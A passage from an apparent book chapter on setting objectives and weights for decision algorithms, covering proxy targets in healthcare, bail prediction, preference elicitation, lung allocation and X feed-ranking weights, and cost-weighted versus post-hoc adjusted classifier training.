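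Shi and Knox prove that their algorithm finds the lowest-cost selection when the graph and the costs are right, but they report no trial of the method on people or on a trained system. It is unclear whether the non-experts it is meant for could draw the right graph, and the studies of business students suggest that many would leave out important aims before they began drawing it.

### Predicting cost when the aim was need

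In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm was meant to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the following year.

The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk scores were above the 97th percentile. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The algorithm did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But at a given number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than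 care for White patients. Obermeyer and his co-authors suggest several reasons, including barriers to getting care and lower trust in doctors.

To estimate the effect of correcting this, they simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients in the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have that year, which no algorithm could have known in advance.

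They also trained new models that differed only in what they predicted:

| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

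The rise from 14.1% to 26.7% is a better guide to what a hospital would achieve by changing the target, although the paper's abstract gives only the larger figures. The table also shows that a hospital mainly trying to find its most expensive patients would do worse with the model that predicts illness.

Doctors corrected little of the bias. They saw additional information about patients scoring above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the programme. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

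The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a target that combined health with cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvements in a later version.

The hospital or the manufacturer could have found the fault before using the algorithm. Drawing a causal graph would have shown that spending depends on access to care as well as on illness, so low spending does not imply good health. They could then have used diagnoses and blood tests already in hospital records to compare how sick different groups of patients were at the same score. Checking the predictions against actual costs could not have revealed the fault, because the algorithm predicted costs accurately.

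The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses. Need matters to the hospital because it assumes the neediest patients will benefit most from the programme. Testing that assumption would require comparing patients who received the extra help with similar patients who didn't.

### Outcomes missing from the target

In the health programme, cost was a poor measure of the main aim. A target can also measure one aim well but leave out others. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) faced this possibility in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, when they compared an algorithm with American judges who decide whether defendants await trial at home or in jail. By law, the decision depends on what the defendant would do if released, and the algorithm predicted the risk of crime.

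The researchers estimated that following the model's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.8% without jailing more people, or reduce the jail population by 42.0% without increasing crime. They could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. But courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers therefore used the behavior of defendants released by lenient judges as some evidence about those whom strict judges would have jailed.

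Judges may also care about outcomes missing from the algorithm's target, a problem called omitted payoff bias. Random assignment does not solve it. Suppose a judge can release only one of two defendants. The first has a 30% chance of committing a minor theft. The second has a 10% chance of committing a minor theft and a 10% chance of committing a violent crime. An algorithm that counts all crimes equally would release the second defendant, whose total risk is only 20%. But if a violent crime is ten times as bad as a minor theft, the expected harm is 0.3 for the first defendant and 1.1 for the second. The judge would be right to release the first, even though the algorithm's choice would reduce the expected number of crimes by a third.

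Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this effect and found that the algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. Those two concerns therefore do not explain why the algorithm seemed better than the judges. The researchers could not rule out every other concern a judge might have, such as whether a defendant would lose custody of a child. But jail usually makes such harms worse, so they seem unlikely to cancel out the benefit of a much smaller jail population.

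Later research has examined the judges' errors and one of the omitted payoffs. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) attributes two-thirds of the gap in release rates between White and Black defendants in the city to the disparate impact of release decisions, after accounting for differences in the risk of misconduct. Designers can measure racial disparity this way and include it when they evaluate a proposed rule.

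Designers could look for omitted payoffs before training a model. They could ask each judge separately what they consider when making a decision, and show them a list of possible concerns in case they forgot any. They could then check how a proposed rule would affect each concern, and ask judges to explain their disagreements with the algorithm. Some explanations would reveal a missing payoff and others would only excuse a bad prediction, but data on crime alone cannot always distinguish them.

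### Aims with no measure in time

A system can use only what it can measure or predict when it acts. Passenger satisfaction is known only after a trip, but a model can predict it from earlier passengers' scores. Predicting the success of a university's graduates, as in Prat's example, is harder because the model would have to learn from people who attended decades ago, under different conditions.

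Shi and Knox assume that every fundamental aim has a set of measures that captures it. When an aim has none, they suggest breaking it into more concrete parts or redefining it. Breaking it up is often sensible, but redefining it can hide the problem. If a hospital redefined need as cost, it would be able to measure need very well under that definition but would still overlook many of its sickest patients.

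In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) describe the same difficulty in recommender systems, which predict clicks as a way of estimating what people prefer. People sometimes click without thinking, so a company with a perfect record of clicks may still not know what its users want. It could survey them, but would then have to decide how much to trust their answers when they conflict with the clicks.

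Software could help by suggesting aims that people have forgotten, proposing measures, and calculating which patients each measure would select. But choosing between the measures is a payoff judgement. The hospital's data can show that predicting illness would select patients who account for more of the chronic conditions and less of the costs, but someone at the hospital has to decide which matters more.

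## Setting the trade-offs between aims

A hospital that wants to reduce both illness and cost has to decide how much it would spend to prevent a given amount of illness. Weights express this trade-off as numbers, and with only two aims, a few questions are enough to find them.

Suppose a passenger would pay £6 for a route that saves 20 minutes but would refuse to pay £12. A minute is then worth between £0.30 and £0.60 to her. The best next question is whether she would pay £9, the middle of the range. If so, a minute is worth at least £0.45. Asking about £2 would add nothing, because she has already accepted £6. Each midpoint question halves the range, so five narrow it to less than a penny. A route planner can then price each minute of travel at a rate within that range and choose between routes the passenger has never seen.

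### Cutting down the possible weights

Suppose the passenger also dislikes hard braking. Saving a minute might be worth anything from £0 to £1 to her, and avoiding a hard stop anything from £0 to £10. On a graph, the possible pairs of weights fill a rectangle. She now chooses between two trips at the same price: one is ten minutes shorter, and the other has one fewer hard stop. If she picks the shorter trip, saving ten minutes is worth more to her than avoiding one hard stop. This rules out the half of the rectangle on one side of its diagonal.

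The remaining triangle has its centre of gravity at £0.67 a minute and £3.33 a stop. Asking whether she would pay £6.67 to save ten minutes cuts the triangle through that point, so either answer removes at least four-ninths of its area.

Shi and Knox use the same idea to fit the weights in their reward functions. Their software finds a central point in the region of weights still under consideration, passes a plane through it, and makes up two trips whose differences match that plane. The person picks one trip, the software discards the weights inconsistent with that choice, and the process repeats until the region is small enough. Only the ratios between weights matter, because doubling all the weights doesn't change any choice.

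The number of questions grows in proportion to n log κ, where n is the number of measures and κ is n times the size of the initial range divided by the error the designers will accept. With ten measures and an acceptable error of a hundredth of the initial range, κ is 1,000 and its base-2 logarithm is about 10, so the formula gives about 100 questions. Halving the acceptable error adds only about ten more. The formula leaves out a constant multiplier, so the true numbers could be several times larger or smaller.

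The made-up trips can be strange. A passenger may have no idea whether she prefers a 31-minute trip for £7.13 with two hard stops to a 9-minute trip for £38.60 with five. Shi and Knox suggest rounding the numbers and moving the trips closer to familiar ones. This makes each question easier to answer, though the cut may no longer go through the middle.

### Swings and gambles

Older methods require fewer but harder judgements. They belong to multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976).

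In swing weighting, the passenger imagines a trip that is as bad as possible on every measure and picks the measure she would most like to improve from worst to best. That improvement, or swing, gets 100 points, and she rates the other swings against it.

| Measure | Worst | Best | Points for the swing | Points per unit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Duration | 60 minutes | 20 minutes | 100 | 2.5 per minute |
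| Cost | £15 | £5 | 50 | 5 per pound |
| Hard stops | 4 | 0 | 25 | 6.25 per stop |

A minute is therefore worth £0.50 to her, and avoiding a hard stop is worth £1.25.

In a standard gamble, she compares a certain trip with a lottery. The certain trip takes 20 minutes but has the worst values on the other two measures. The lottery gives her the best trip on every measure with probability p, and otherwise the worst on every measure. If she is indifferent between the two when p is 0.57, the weight on duration is 0.57, which matches duration's share of the 175 swing points.

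Gambles take longer than swings, but unlike swings they test whether a weighted sum fits her preferences and show her attitude to risk. If the weights for the three measures add up to 1, a weighted sum may fit. If they add up to only 0.7, the improvements are worth more together than separately, and no weighted sum will fit. As for risk, she might prefer a certain 45-minute trip to an even chance of 20 or 60 minutes, perhaps because she has a train to catch. A planner that penalises every minute equally would choose the gamble, which takes 40 minutes on average.

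Standard gambles therefore suit decisions with serious and uncertain outcomes, such as whether to operate, provided the people answering are comfortable with probabilities. Swing weighting is usually good enough when outcomes are fairly predictable and there are many measures to weight. Shi and Knox's method is easier at each step, since the person only chooses between two trips, but it takes many more steps.

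### Answers that depend on the question

All of these methods assume that the passenger has stable weights for the questions to uncover. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence against this.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971) asked 173 students to choose between pairs of bets, one likely to win a small amount and the other a long shot at a larger one. Later, the students put a price on each bet. Of these students, 127 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the likelier bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate this result in 1979 by paying people according to their answers, but it persisted.

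Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic (1988) found a similar reversal in a policy problem in which 600 people a year die in traffic accidents. One programme would cut deaths to 500 for $55 million, and another would cut them to 570 for $12 million. About two-thirds of people chose the first, which saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, so they must have valued a life at $614,000 or more. When people instead filled in the first programme's cost to make the two programmes equally good, over 90% gave a figure below $55 million, which implies that they valued a life at less than $614,000.

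A designer who used only one of these formats would get a clear answer and have no reason to doubt it. Asking in both formats takes little extra effort, and if the answers differ widely, the designer has reason to talk to people before choosing a number.

People also tend to neglect the range of outcomes. Suppose the most expensive trip in the table cost £25 instead of £15. The cost swing would be twice as large, so it should get 100 points. If the passenger still gave it 50, because cost feels "half as important" as time, the planner would value a minute at £1. Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found in an experiment that people adjusted their weights too little when the range changed.

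In an extreme case, William Desvousges and colleagues (1993) surveyed separate groups on what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. That is 4 cents per bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the last. The respondents may have been expressing concern for birds in general, but in that case their answers can't be used to set a weight per bird.

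The best protection is to put amounts in the question, as in "Would you pay £9 to save 20 minutes?" Without amounts, a question such as "Is cost more important than time?" has no useful answer.

### Why no conflict ever appears

Shi and Knox describe the set of weights that their procedure produces as "guaranteed to be consistent and conflict-free". This is true only because the procedure never includes a choice that could reveal a conflict. Every plane cuts through the inside of the remaining region, so some weights are always left, whichever trip the person chooses.

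Suppose the first passenger values a minute at £0.50 but misreads the £9 question and refuses. The range becomes £0.30 to £0.45. She accepts £7.50, £8.25 and every later offer, so the range narrows towards £0.45. Her answers are consistent, but the weight is 10% too low and no later answer can correct it. Asking her about £9 again would expose the mistake, because she would accept. Shi and Knox's method never asks the same question twice, which they count as an advantage.

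Mistakes are likely in a long interview. If each of 100 answers has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake is 87%. Many mistakes will do little harm, because late questions concern small differences, but an early one can rule out the true weights. The same problem arises if the person's preferences don't fit a weighted sum. The procedure still produces weights, with no sign that anything is wrong.

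When the true weight lies outside the range, the person gives the same answer over and over, as the passenger did, so a run of identical answers can be a sign of this error. If her true value were equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the chance of five acceptances in a row would be only 1 in 32. A more reliable check is to repeat some early questions in different words and, if the answers change, restore the weights that those questions ruled out. This is less efficient, but statistical models fitted to noisy comparisons can use the repeated answers.

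### Weights for donated lungs

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, a computer ranks the patients who could receive them. Until 2023 it sorted patients into 36 classes, partly by distance. A patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not move ahead of one 249 miles away, no matter how much more urgent their case was. Since March 2023 it has given each patient a single score, which is a weighted sum.

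The OPTN, the network that runs the system, used several methods to find the weights, which Miller and Alcorn (2021) describe in a briefing to its board, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*. Analysts first worked out which weights would best reproduce the old rules for adult donors. Proximity got 81%, medical priority 10%, blood type 5% and age 4%.

The OPTN also invited the public and transplant professionals to compare the aims in pairs, and 196 people took part. They gave priority to children, survival before and after a transplant, and patients whose biology makes them hard to match. They generally put efficiency, which includes distance, near the bottom, although respondents from the organisations that recover organs ranked it higher. The old rules had thus given most of the weight to something most respondents thought fairly unimportant. Past allocations followed those rules,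 so inferring the community's values from them would have been a mistake.

The committee in charge had ten sets of weights simulated in two rounds instead of simply adopting the survey results. Researchers at MIT calculated how much each aim would gain from extra weight. They found, for example, that raising the weight for children above 30% brought no further gain. The first round had included weights of 31% for children, and the second used 20%. The committee also asked how much more urgent an adult's case would have to be for the adult to rank above a child. This is a better question than whether urgency matters more than age, because its answer is an amount.

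The *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, lists the weights before and after a later change. The middle column shows one of the alternatives the committee had simulated in 2021.

| Part of the score | From 2023 | Simulated in 2021 | From May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survival on the waiting list | 25 | 22.5 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 25 | 22.5 | 23.6 |
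| Hard-to-match biology | 15 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Children and past organ donors | 25 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Distance and travel | 10 | 15 | 15 |

The first correction came within months. Patients with blood type O can receive lungs only from type O donors, and their transplant rate fell after the launch. Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment that HRSA published, attributes the fall to the end of the old priority for patients with the same blood type as the donor, an effect the simulations had underestimated. In September 2023 the OPTN raised the points for type O to 5, the most any patient could get for blood type, and left the weight on blood type unchanged. The fault was in the scale that converted blood type into points, so choosing the weights more carefully would not have revealed it.

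The second change was more controversial. In October 2025 HRSA reported that hospitals and organ recovery organisations had increasingly bypassed the ranking since the new score was introduced. The OPTN board voted in November to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cut the other weights in proportion. HRSA's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* lists the aims as shorter travel, simpler logistics and better compliance.

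A proportional cut leaves the trade-offs among the other aims as they were, but distance now counts for 59% more relative to survival on the waiting list. Suppose two patients differ only in urgency and distance, each scored from 0 to 1. The more distant patient is ahead by 0.2 on urgency and the nearer one by 0.4 on distance. With the 2023 weights the distant patient wins by 5 points to 4, but with the new ones the nearer patient wins by 6 to 4.7. (The board also replaced the distance scale, so real scores changed for that reason too.)

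According to the Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, the medical experts on the lung committee unanimously opposed the change, and the board skipped the usual public comment beforehand. Sinha argues that the board used patients' points to solve an operational problem. Whether Sinha is right depends on why staff were bypassing the ranking. If the patients at the top were too far away for the lungs to reach them in good condition, the old weight on distance was probably too low. If staff were bypassing the ranking out of habit or convenience, enforcing the rules would have been a more direct remedy. HRSA says the new weights will not completely solve the problem.

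Sinha's deeper objection is that the score rewards urgency without limit, although beyond some point a sicker patient benefits less from a transplant. The points for survival after transplant are meant to offset this. But because the score is a sum, extra urgency adds the same number of points even when the patient is already too ill to benefit much.

### Weights for a social media feed

To rank the posts in its main feed, X, formerly Twitter, uses a trained model to estimate the probability that a user will like each post, reply to it, report it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight from a configuration file and adds up the results.

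Twitter first published its weights in 2023, and Elon Musk promised to keep the code up to date. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted one early update to the file, but Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code* said in 2026 that X had not kept the promise. X published the weights again in August 2026, in a release that Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* describes as much larger than earlier ones. X still withheld the systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules.

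The 2023 figures below come from PostEverywhere, which attributes them to Twitter's documentation. Most of the August figures are in *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the code, and in The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026). The last column and the August figure for "not interested" come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model.

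| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 between mutual followers |
| Copy the link | not listed | 20 | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (all negative feedback) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The 20 for replies between mutual followers is not new, since the August code already added a bonus of 15 to the usual 5.

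Changing these weights can reverse the order of two posts even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of marking it "not interested". For post B, the chances are 4%, 3% and 0.3%. B ranks higher under the 2023 weights, with a score of 0.203 to A's 0.111, but A ranks higher under the August 2026 weights, with 0.057 to B's 0.040.

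Only the ratios between weights matter, so a weight can meaningfully rise or fall only relative to another weight. Mick reports that "not interested" now carries a larger penalty, and the number has risen by 29% since August. But the weight on a like has risen by 42%, so the penalty has fallen from 86 likes to 79. Relative to copying a link, whose weight hasn't changed, the penalty has risen by 29%.

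The weights multiply predicted probabilities, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, and the formula does not count reports at all. Users have also misread the weights as points per action, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Kahawatungu's *X Algorithm Update* makes the same mistake when it warns that a user who taps "not interested" takes 53.07 points, the weight at the time, off the post's score. A predicted 1% chance of that tap would lower the score by about 0.53.

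According to a comment in the code, one reason for the large weights is that rare actions need them to affect the ranking. Fraud is rare too, but the bank set its payoff at −100 because a fraud loses 100, and accounted for its rarity in the probability. If X raises a weight because an action is rare, the weight no longer measures how good or bad that action is, so it would be a mistake to read −234 as X's view of the harm behind a report. There may still be a good reason to raise the weight, since a rare action could be stronger evidence of what a user thinks.

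The weighted sum also needs corrections because it scores each post as if the others were absent. A user who would enjoy one post by a favourite author probably doesn't want eight in a row, so X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, down to a minimum of 0.25. People chose these multipliers too, and they may affect what users see as much as the published weights do.

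### Whose answers count

So far each set of answers has come from one person. Suppose three people share a car and value a minute saved at £0.10, £0.30 and £1.10. The average is £0.50 and the median £0.30. A toll road would save 20 minutes and cost each of them £8, or £0.40 per minute saved. A planner would take the road if it used the average but not if it used the median. The time saved is worth £30 to the group and the tolls total £24, but two of the three would lose by taking the road. If the third passenger compensated them, everyone could gain. Without compensation, choosing between the average and the median is a question of fairness, which more precise answers from the passengers won't settle.

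For the lung score, the OPTN had to make the same sort of choice on behalf of people who will never meet. Its 196 respondents volunteered, and patients too ill to fill in a questionnaire were probably under-represented. Staff who recover organs gave more weight to efficiency, perhaps because they know the practical difficulties or because longer journeys make their own work harder. Averaging all the answers together hides this disagreement. Reporting each group separately, as the OPTN did to some extent, lets a committee ask why they differ.

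X's users can read the weights only after the company has set them. This still lets outsiders notice changes and object to them, but it also helps people game the ranking. By late 2026 X was labelling posts that fish for replies. Mick quotes X's description of the label, which says that predicted replies to such posts do not count in the ranking, but could not confirm that the exclusion was already in effect.

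Someone also has to decide when to reconsider the weights. X changed its weight for "not interested" at least four times between August and the release Mick describes. The OPTN normally simulates a change and asks for comments before making it, which takes much longer but gives patients and doctors a chance to spot mistakes. It could also decide in advance what would trigger a review, such as a fall in the transplant rate for one blood type.

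Even a narrow review affects every aim, because the points have to add up to 100. The 2025 vote was about distance, but it also reduced the maximum for blood type from 5 points to 4.72, taking back a little of what type O patients had gained in 2023. Sinha notes that no published analysis has estimated the combined effect of these changes on those patients.

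## Placing the cost of errors in a prediction system

Suppose a hospital wants software that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and its doctors judge a missed case to be 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The engineers can build this ratio into the loss function, which shapes what the model learns, or they can train the model without it and put it in the decision rule that turns the model's output into a treatment decision.

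Treatment is right when the patient's chance of pneumonia, q, is above 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. The arithmetic is the same as for the bank's cut-off for card payments.

### What weighting does to the model's reports

Engineers usually train classifiers with the logarithmic loss, also called cross-entropy. If the model reports a chance p of pneumonia, its penalty is −log p when the patient has the disease and −log(1 − p) when the patient doesn't. The average penalty is

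−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

The expected loss is lowest when p = q, so the model does best when it outputs the true probability. Statisticians call a loss function "strictly proper" if the true probability is always the single best prediction.

To build in the doctors' judgement, the engineers multiply the penalty for pneumonia patients by 99. The average becomes

−99q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

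and setting its derivative to zero gives

p = 99q/(99q + 1 − q)

| True chance of pneumonia | Best report with the weighted loss |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% |
| 50% | 99% |

A doctor who read the weighted model's reports as probabilities would be badly misled. But a 50% cut-off on those reports selects the same patients as a 1% cut-off on the true chances. If the weighted and unweighted models learned equally well from the X-rays, the engineers could apply the factor of 99 either in training or in the cut-off and select the same patients.

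Engineers can get much the same effect by changing the training data. They can copy each pneumonia image 99 times, or keep only one in 99 of the others. Elkan proved what proportions are needed for any cut-off. Discarding images wastes data, while copying them slows training and can have side effects. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) weights a robot's past failures by how much harm they did, and warns that part of one model's improvement may come from the copying itself.

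### Testing the aligned learning premise

It seems sensible to train a model on the objective people will use to judge it. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives this reason for expecting weighted training to help. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) call this belief the "aligned learning premise" in *Misaligned by Design*. The premise is that training on a person's objective improves performance on it, because the objective can then influence what the model learns.

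They tested it by training models in two ways. Weighted training put the weights in the loss function. The alternative used the ordinary logarithmic loss and then adjusted the reports with the formula above, or its equivalent for more than two classes.

Their main dataset, ChestX-ray14, contains 112,120 frontal chest X-rays with computer-generated labels for fourteen diseases. They kept the 91,324 images with a single label (including "no finding") and used 70% for training, 20% for testing and 10% for validation. The model was a 121-layer convolutional network, a standard design for images, pretrained on ordinary photographs.

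They also used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, with an 86-million-parameter vision transformer. In most tests, one class counted 99 times as much as any other. In one X-ray test, they instead weighted every class by the inverse of its frequency. They ran each version five times.

They compared the methods on the weighted loss, where lower is better, and on "classification utility", where higher is better. Classification utility counts only correct classifications and gives more weight to those in the emphasised class. The table shows the averages.

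| Emphasised class | Loss, weighted training | Loss, adjusted afterwards | Utility, weighted training | Utility, adjusted afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| All diseases, by inverse frequency | 0.723 | 0.696 | 0.125 | 0.130 |
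| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Adjusting after training gave a lower weighted loss than weighted training in all seven tests, although only weighted training had used that loss during training. In every test except infiltration, the worst run with later adjustment was better than the best run of weighted training. For pneumonia, later adjustment gave a 7% lower average loss.

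The gains in utility were smaller. The loss for cats fell by 27%, for example, but the utility rose by only 0.001, because the model already classified nearly every image correctly. The pneumonia result is more interesting, but it probably rests on only about 55 test cases, since pneumonia made up 0.3% of the training images. Autor and his co-authors also took each run's best result on the test images, which overstates the performance of both methods, though probably about equally.

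Two definitions of alignment help separate these results. A loss function has "external alignment" if, combined with a decision rule, it produces a system that maximises the person's expected payoff. It has "internal alignment" if it produces the model that does best on that same loss function. Weighted training fell short on internal alignment all seven times, and on external alignment it fell short five times and tied twice.

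Ignoring the costs is still unsafe. Unadjusted reports from unweighted training did much worse on both pneumonia measures than reports from weighted training. Foster Provost warned in 2000 that using a standard classifier without adjusting its cut-off "may well be a critical mistake".

### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues explain their results by treating a classifier as if it did two jobs, learning how likely each disease is from the X-ray and choosing what to report based on that. Real networks don't work in two separate steps, but the split makes it possible to see how the weights affect each job.

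Weighting the loss corrects how the system chooses a diagnosis. The paper's main theorem shows that, with a strictly proper loss, the best weighted report for each diagnosis is its expected payoff divided by the sum of expected payoffs over all diagnoses. A system that picks the diagnosis with the highest report therefore picks the one with the highest expected payoff.

Weighting can also reduce how much the loss falls when the model gets better at telling patients apart. Training changes the network in small steps that reduce the loss, so a distinction that barely reduces the loss has little influence on the trained network.

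Suppose the model cannot distinguish between patients in a group whose average chance of pneumonia is 30%, but could learn to split them into two equal groups with chances of 10% and 50%. Learning this split would reduce the average penalty by 0.102 with the unweighted loss, but by only 0.008 with the weighted loss (scaled so that the two weights average 1). With the weighted loss, the model's output would hardly change, going from about 98% for the combined group to 92% and 99% for the two smaller groups.

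| What the model learns | Fall in unweighted loss | Fall in weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To split a 30% group into 10% and 50% | 0.102 | 0.008 |
| To split a 1% group into 0.2% and 1.8% | 0.0037 | 0.0041 |

Making both weights larger would not restore the incentive. Engineers would normally have to take smaller training steps to compensate.

The bottom row complicates the argument. Splitting the 1% group changes who gets treated, and the weighted loss rewards that split slightly more than the unweighted loss does. Treatment stays the same when the 30% group is split, because both halves are far above the cut-off. The weighted loss therefore discourages learning mostly where learning has no direct effect on treatment. Autor and his co-authors acknowledge that weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities and might even be best where the early stages of learning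 are very easy.

One possible reason weighted training did worse is that a network learns what pneumonia looks like from the clearer cases and then applies this to the doubtful ones. If weighting slows the early learning, the network may never become good at the distinctions that matter.

Noise is another possibility. There were probably about 190 pneumonia images in the training set, and a weight of 99 gives them nearly a quarter of the total weight. The model may then learn accidental features of those few images. Autor and his co-authors consider a related statistical explanation, that equal weights use the data more efficiently. They reject it because it also implies that unweighted training does better without any adjustment, which is false. Their argument isn't conclusive, because unadjusted reports are far too low for the weighted loss and would score badly however much the model had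 learned.

The cause must involve imperfect training or limited data. Multiplying the odds of pneumonia by 99 requires changing only one number in the network's last layer, so a network trained on the weighted loss could in principle produce exactly the same reports as one adjusted afterwards. With unlimited data and a perfect training method, weighted training would have done at least as well on that loss as adjusting afterwards.

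### A smaller effect with two classes

Three of the four co-authors had already studied the same X-rays as a choice between pneumonia and no pneumonia in *Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2022). They trained 480 models with each of three weightings (7 to 3, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1) and averaged the outputs of 96 models for every image.

The reports closely matched the formula for p, so the models were choosing correctly. Caplin and his co-authors then checked what the models had learned by converting each set of reports for use with the other loss functions. On the 99-to-1 loss, the models trained on it scored 0.01370, and those trained on the 7-to-3 loss scored 0.01365.

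The difference is only 0.4%, but its direction contradicts the account in which training picks the best option from a fixed set of things it could learn. If that account were right, models trained on a loss function would always do at least as well on that loss as models trained on a different one. Caplin and his co-authors reject it statistically (p = 0.0014). They find that the models behaved as if learning had a cost, which training balanced against the loss. They call this a "pseudo-cost" because it need not match the cost of computing time or energy. The evidence for this second account is weaker, since only 53% of their resampled datasets fitted it exactly.

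Autor and his co-authors suggest that the problem grows with the number of classes, which would explain why they found a larger effect. But averaging 96 models also removes a lot of noise, and the earlier study compared different weights with each other rather than comparing weighted with unweighted training. It is hard to tell which of these differences matters most.

### Where weighting does better

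The theorem in *Misaligned by Design* applies to any strictly proper loss, provided the payoff table has no negative entries and every state has at least one action worth more than zero. Designers can always meet these conditions by adding the same amount to every entry. The theorem covers only how the system chooses, and the evidence that weighting harms learning comes from experiments on two kinds of network, which Autor and colleagues published in a working paper without peer review.

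Other researchers have found clear benefits from weighting errors during training, particularly in small models. Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) prove in *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency* that changing the cut-off cannot always fix a simple model trained with all errors weighted equally.

Their example works like a medical test that hospitals run on different machines. On a machine of scale s, sick patients average +s and healthy patients average −s, with a standard deviation of s in both groups. Half of all patients are sick. If a false alarm and a missed case are equally bad, the machine's scale doesn't matter, because a patient with a positive reading is probably sick whatever the scale. A linear model, which can only add up its inputs with fixed weights, therefore learns to give the scale zero weight.

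Now suppose a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is a one in six chance of sickness. A reading of −0.1 means a 45% chance of sickness on a machine of scale 1, but only 12% on a machine of scale 0.1, so only the first patient needs treatment. The linear model gives both patients the same score, so no cut-off can separate them. A model trained with missed cases weighted five times as heavily as false alarms can learn to use the scale.

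Finocchiaro and her co-authors also trained linear models on samples of 500 examples and averaged the results over 100 random draws. On the German credit data, with costs of 5 and 1, the average cost was 0.80 with ordinary training, 0.69 after a search for the best cut-off, and 0.63 with weighted logarithmic loss. Results on two three-class datasets were mixed. The gap narrowed with a larger network.

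Their proof covers losses made of straight-line pieces, such as a weighted "hinge" loss, which is designed only to put each patient on the correct side of the cut-off. They show that weighting the logarithmic loss instead, as engineers usually do, can still lead a linear model to the wrong boundary.

*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion about decisions such as how much stock to order. Estimating the probabilities first leads to better decisions if the family of models includes the true one and there is plenty of data, but choosing the model by the quality of its decisions is better if the family leaves out the true one. The proofs cover smoothly varying decisions rather than a choice between treating and not treating, but whether the family includes the true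 model may also explain why large networks and linear models give opposite results.

Some methods also build costs into boosting, which trains a series of simple classifiers, each focused on the earlier ones' mistakes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) describes AdaCost, which raises the weight on costly mistakes faster than on less costly ones and has a tighter upper bound than ordinary boosting on the total cost of errors on the training data. According to Autor and his co-authors, Toon Vanderschueren and colleagues found in 2022 that including costs at all matters more than where in the system they are included.

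### A practical rule

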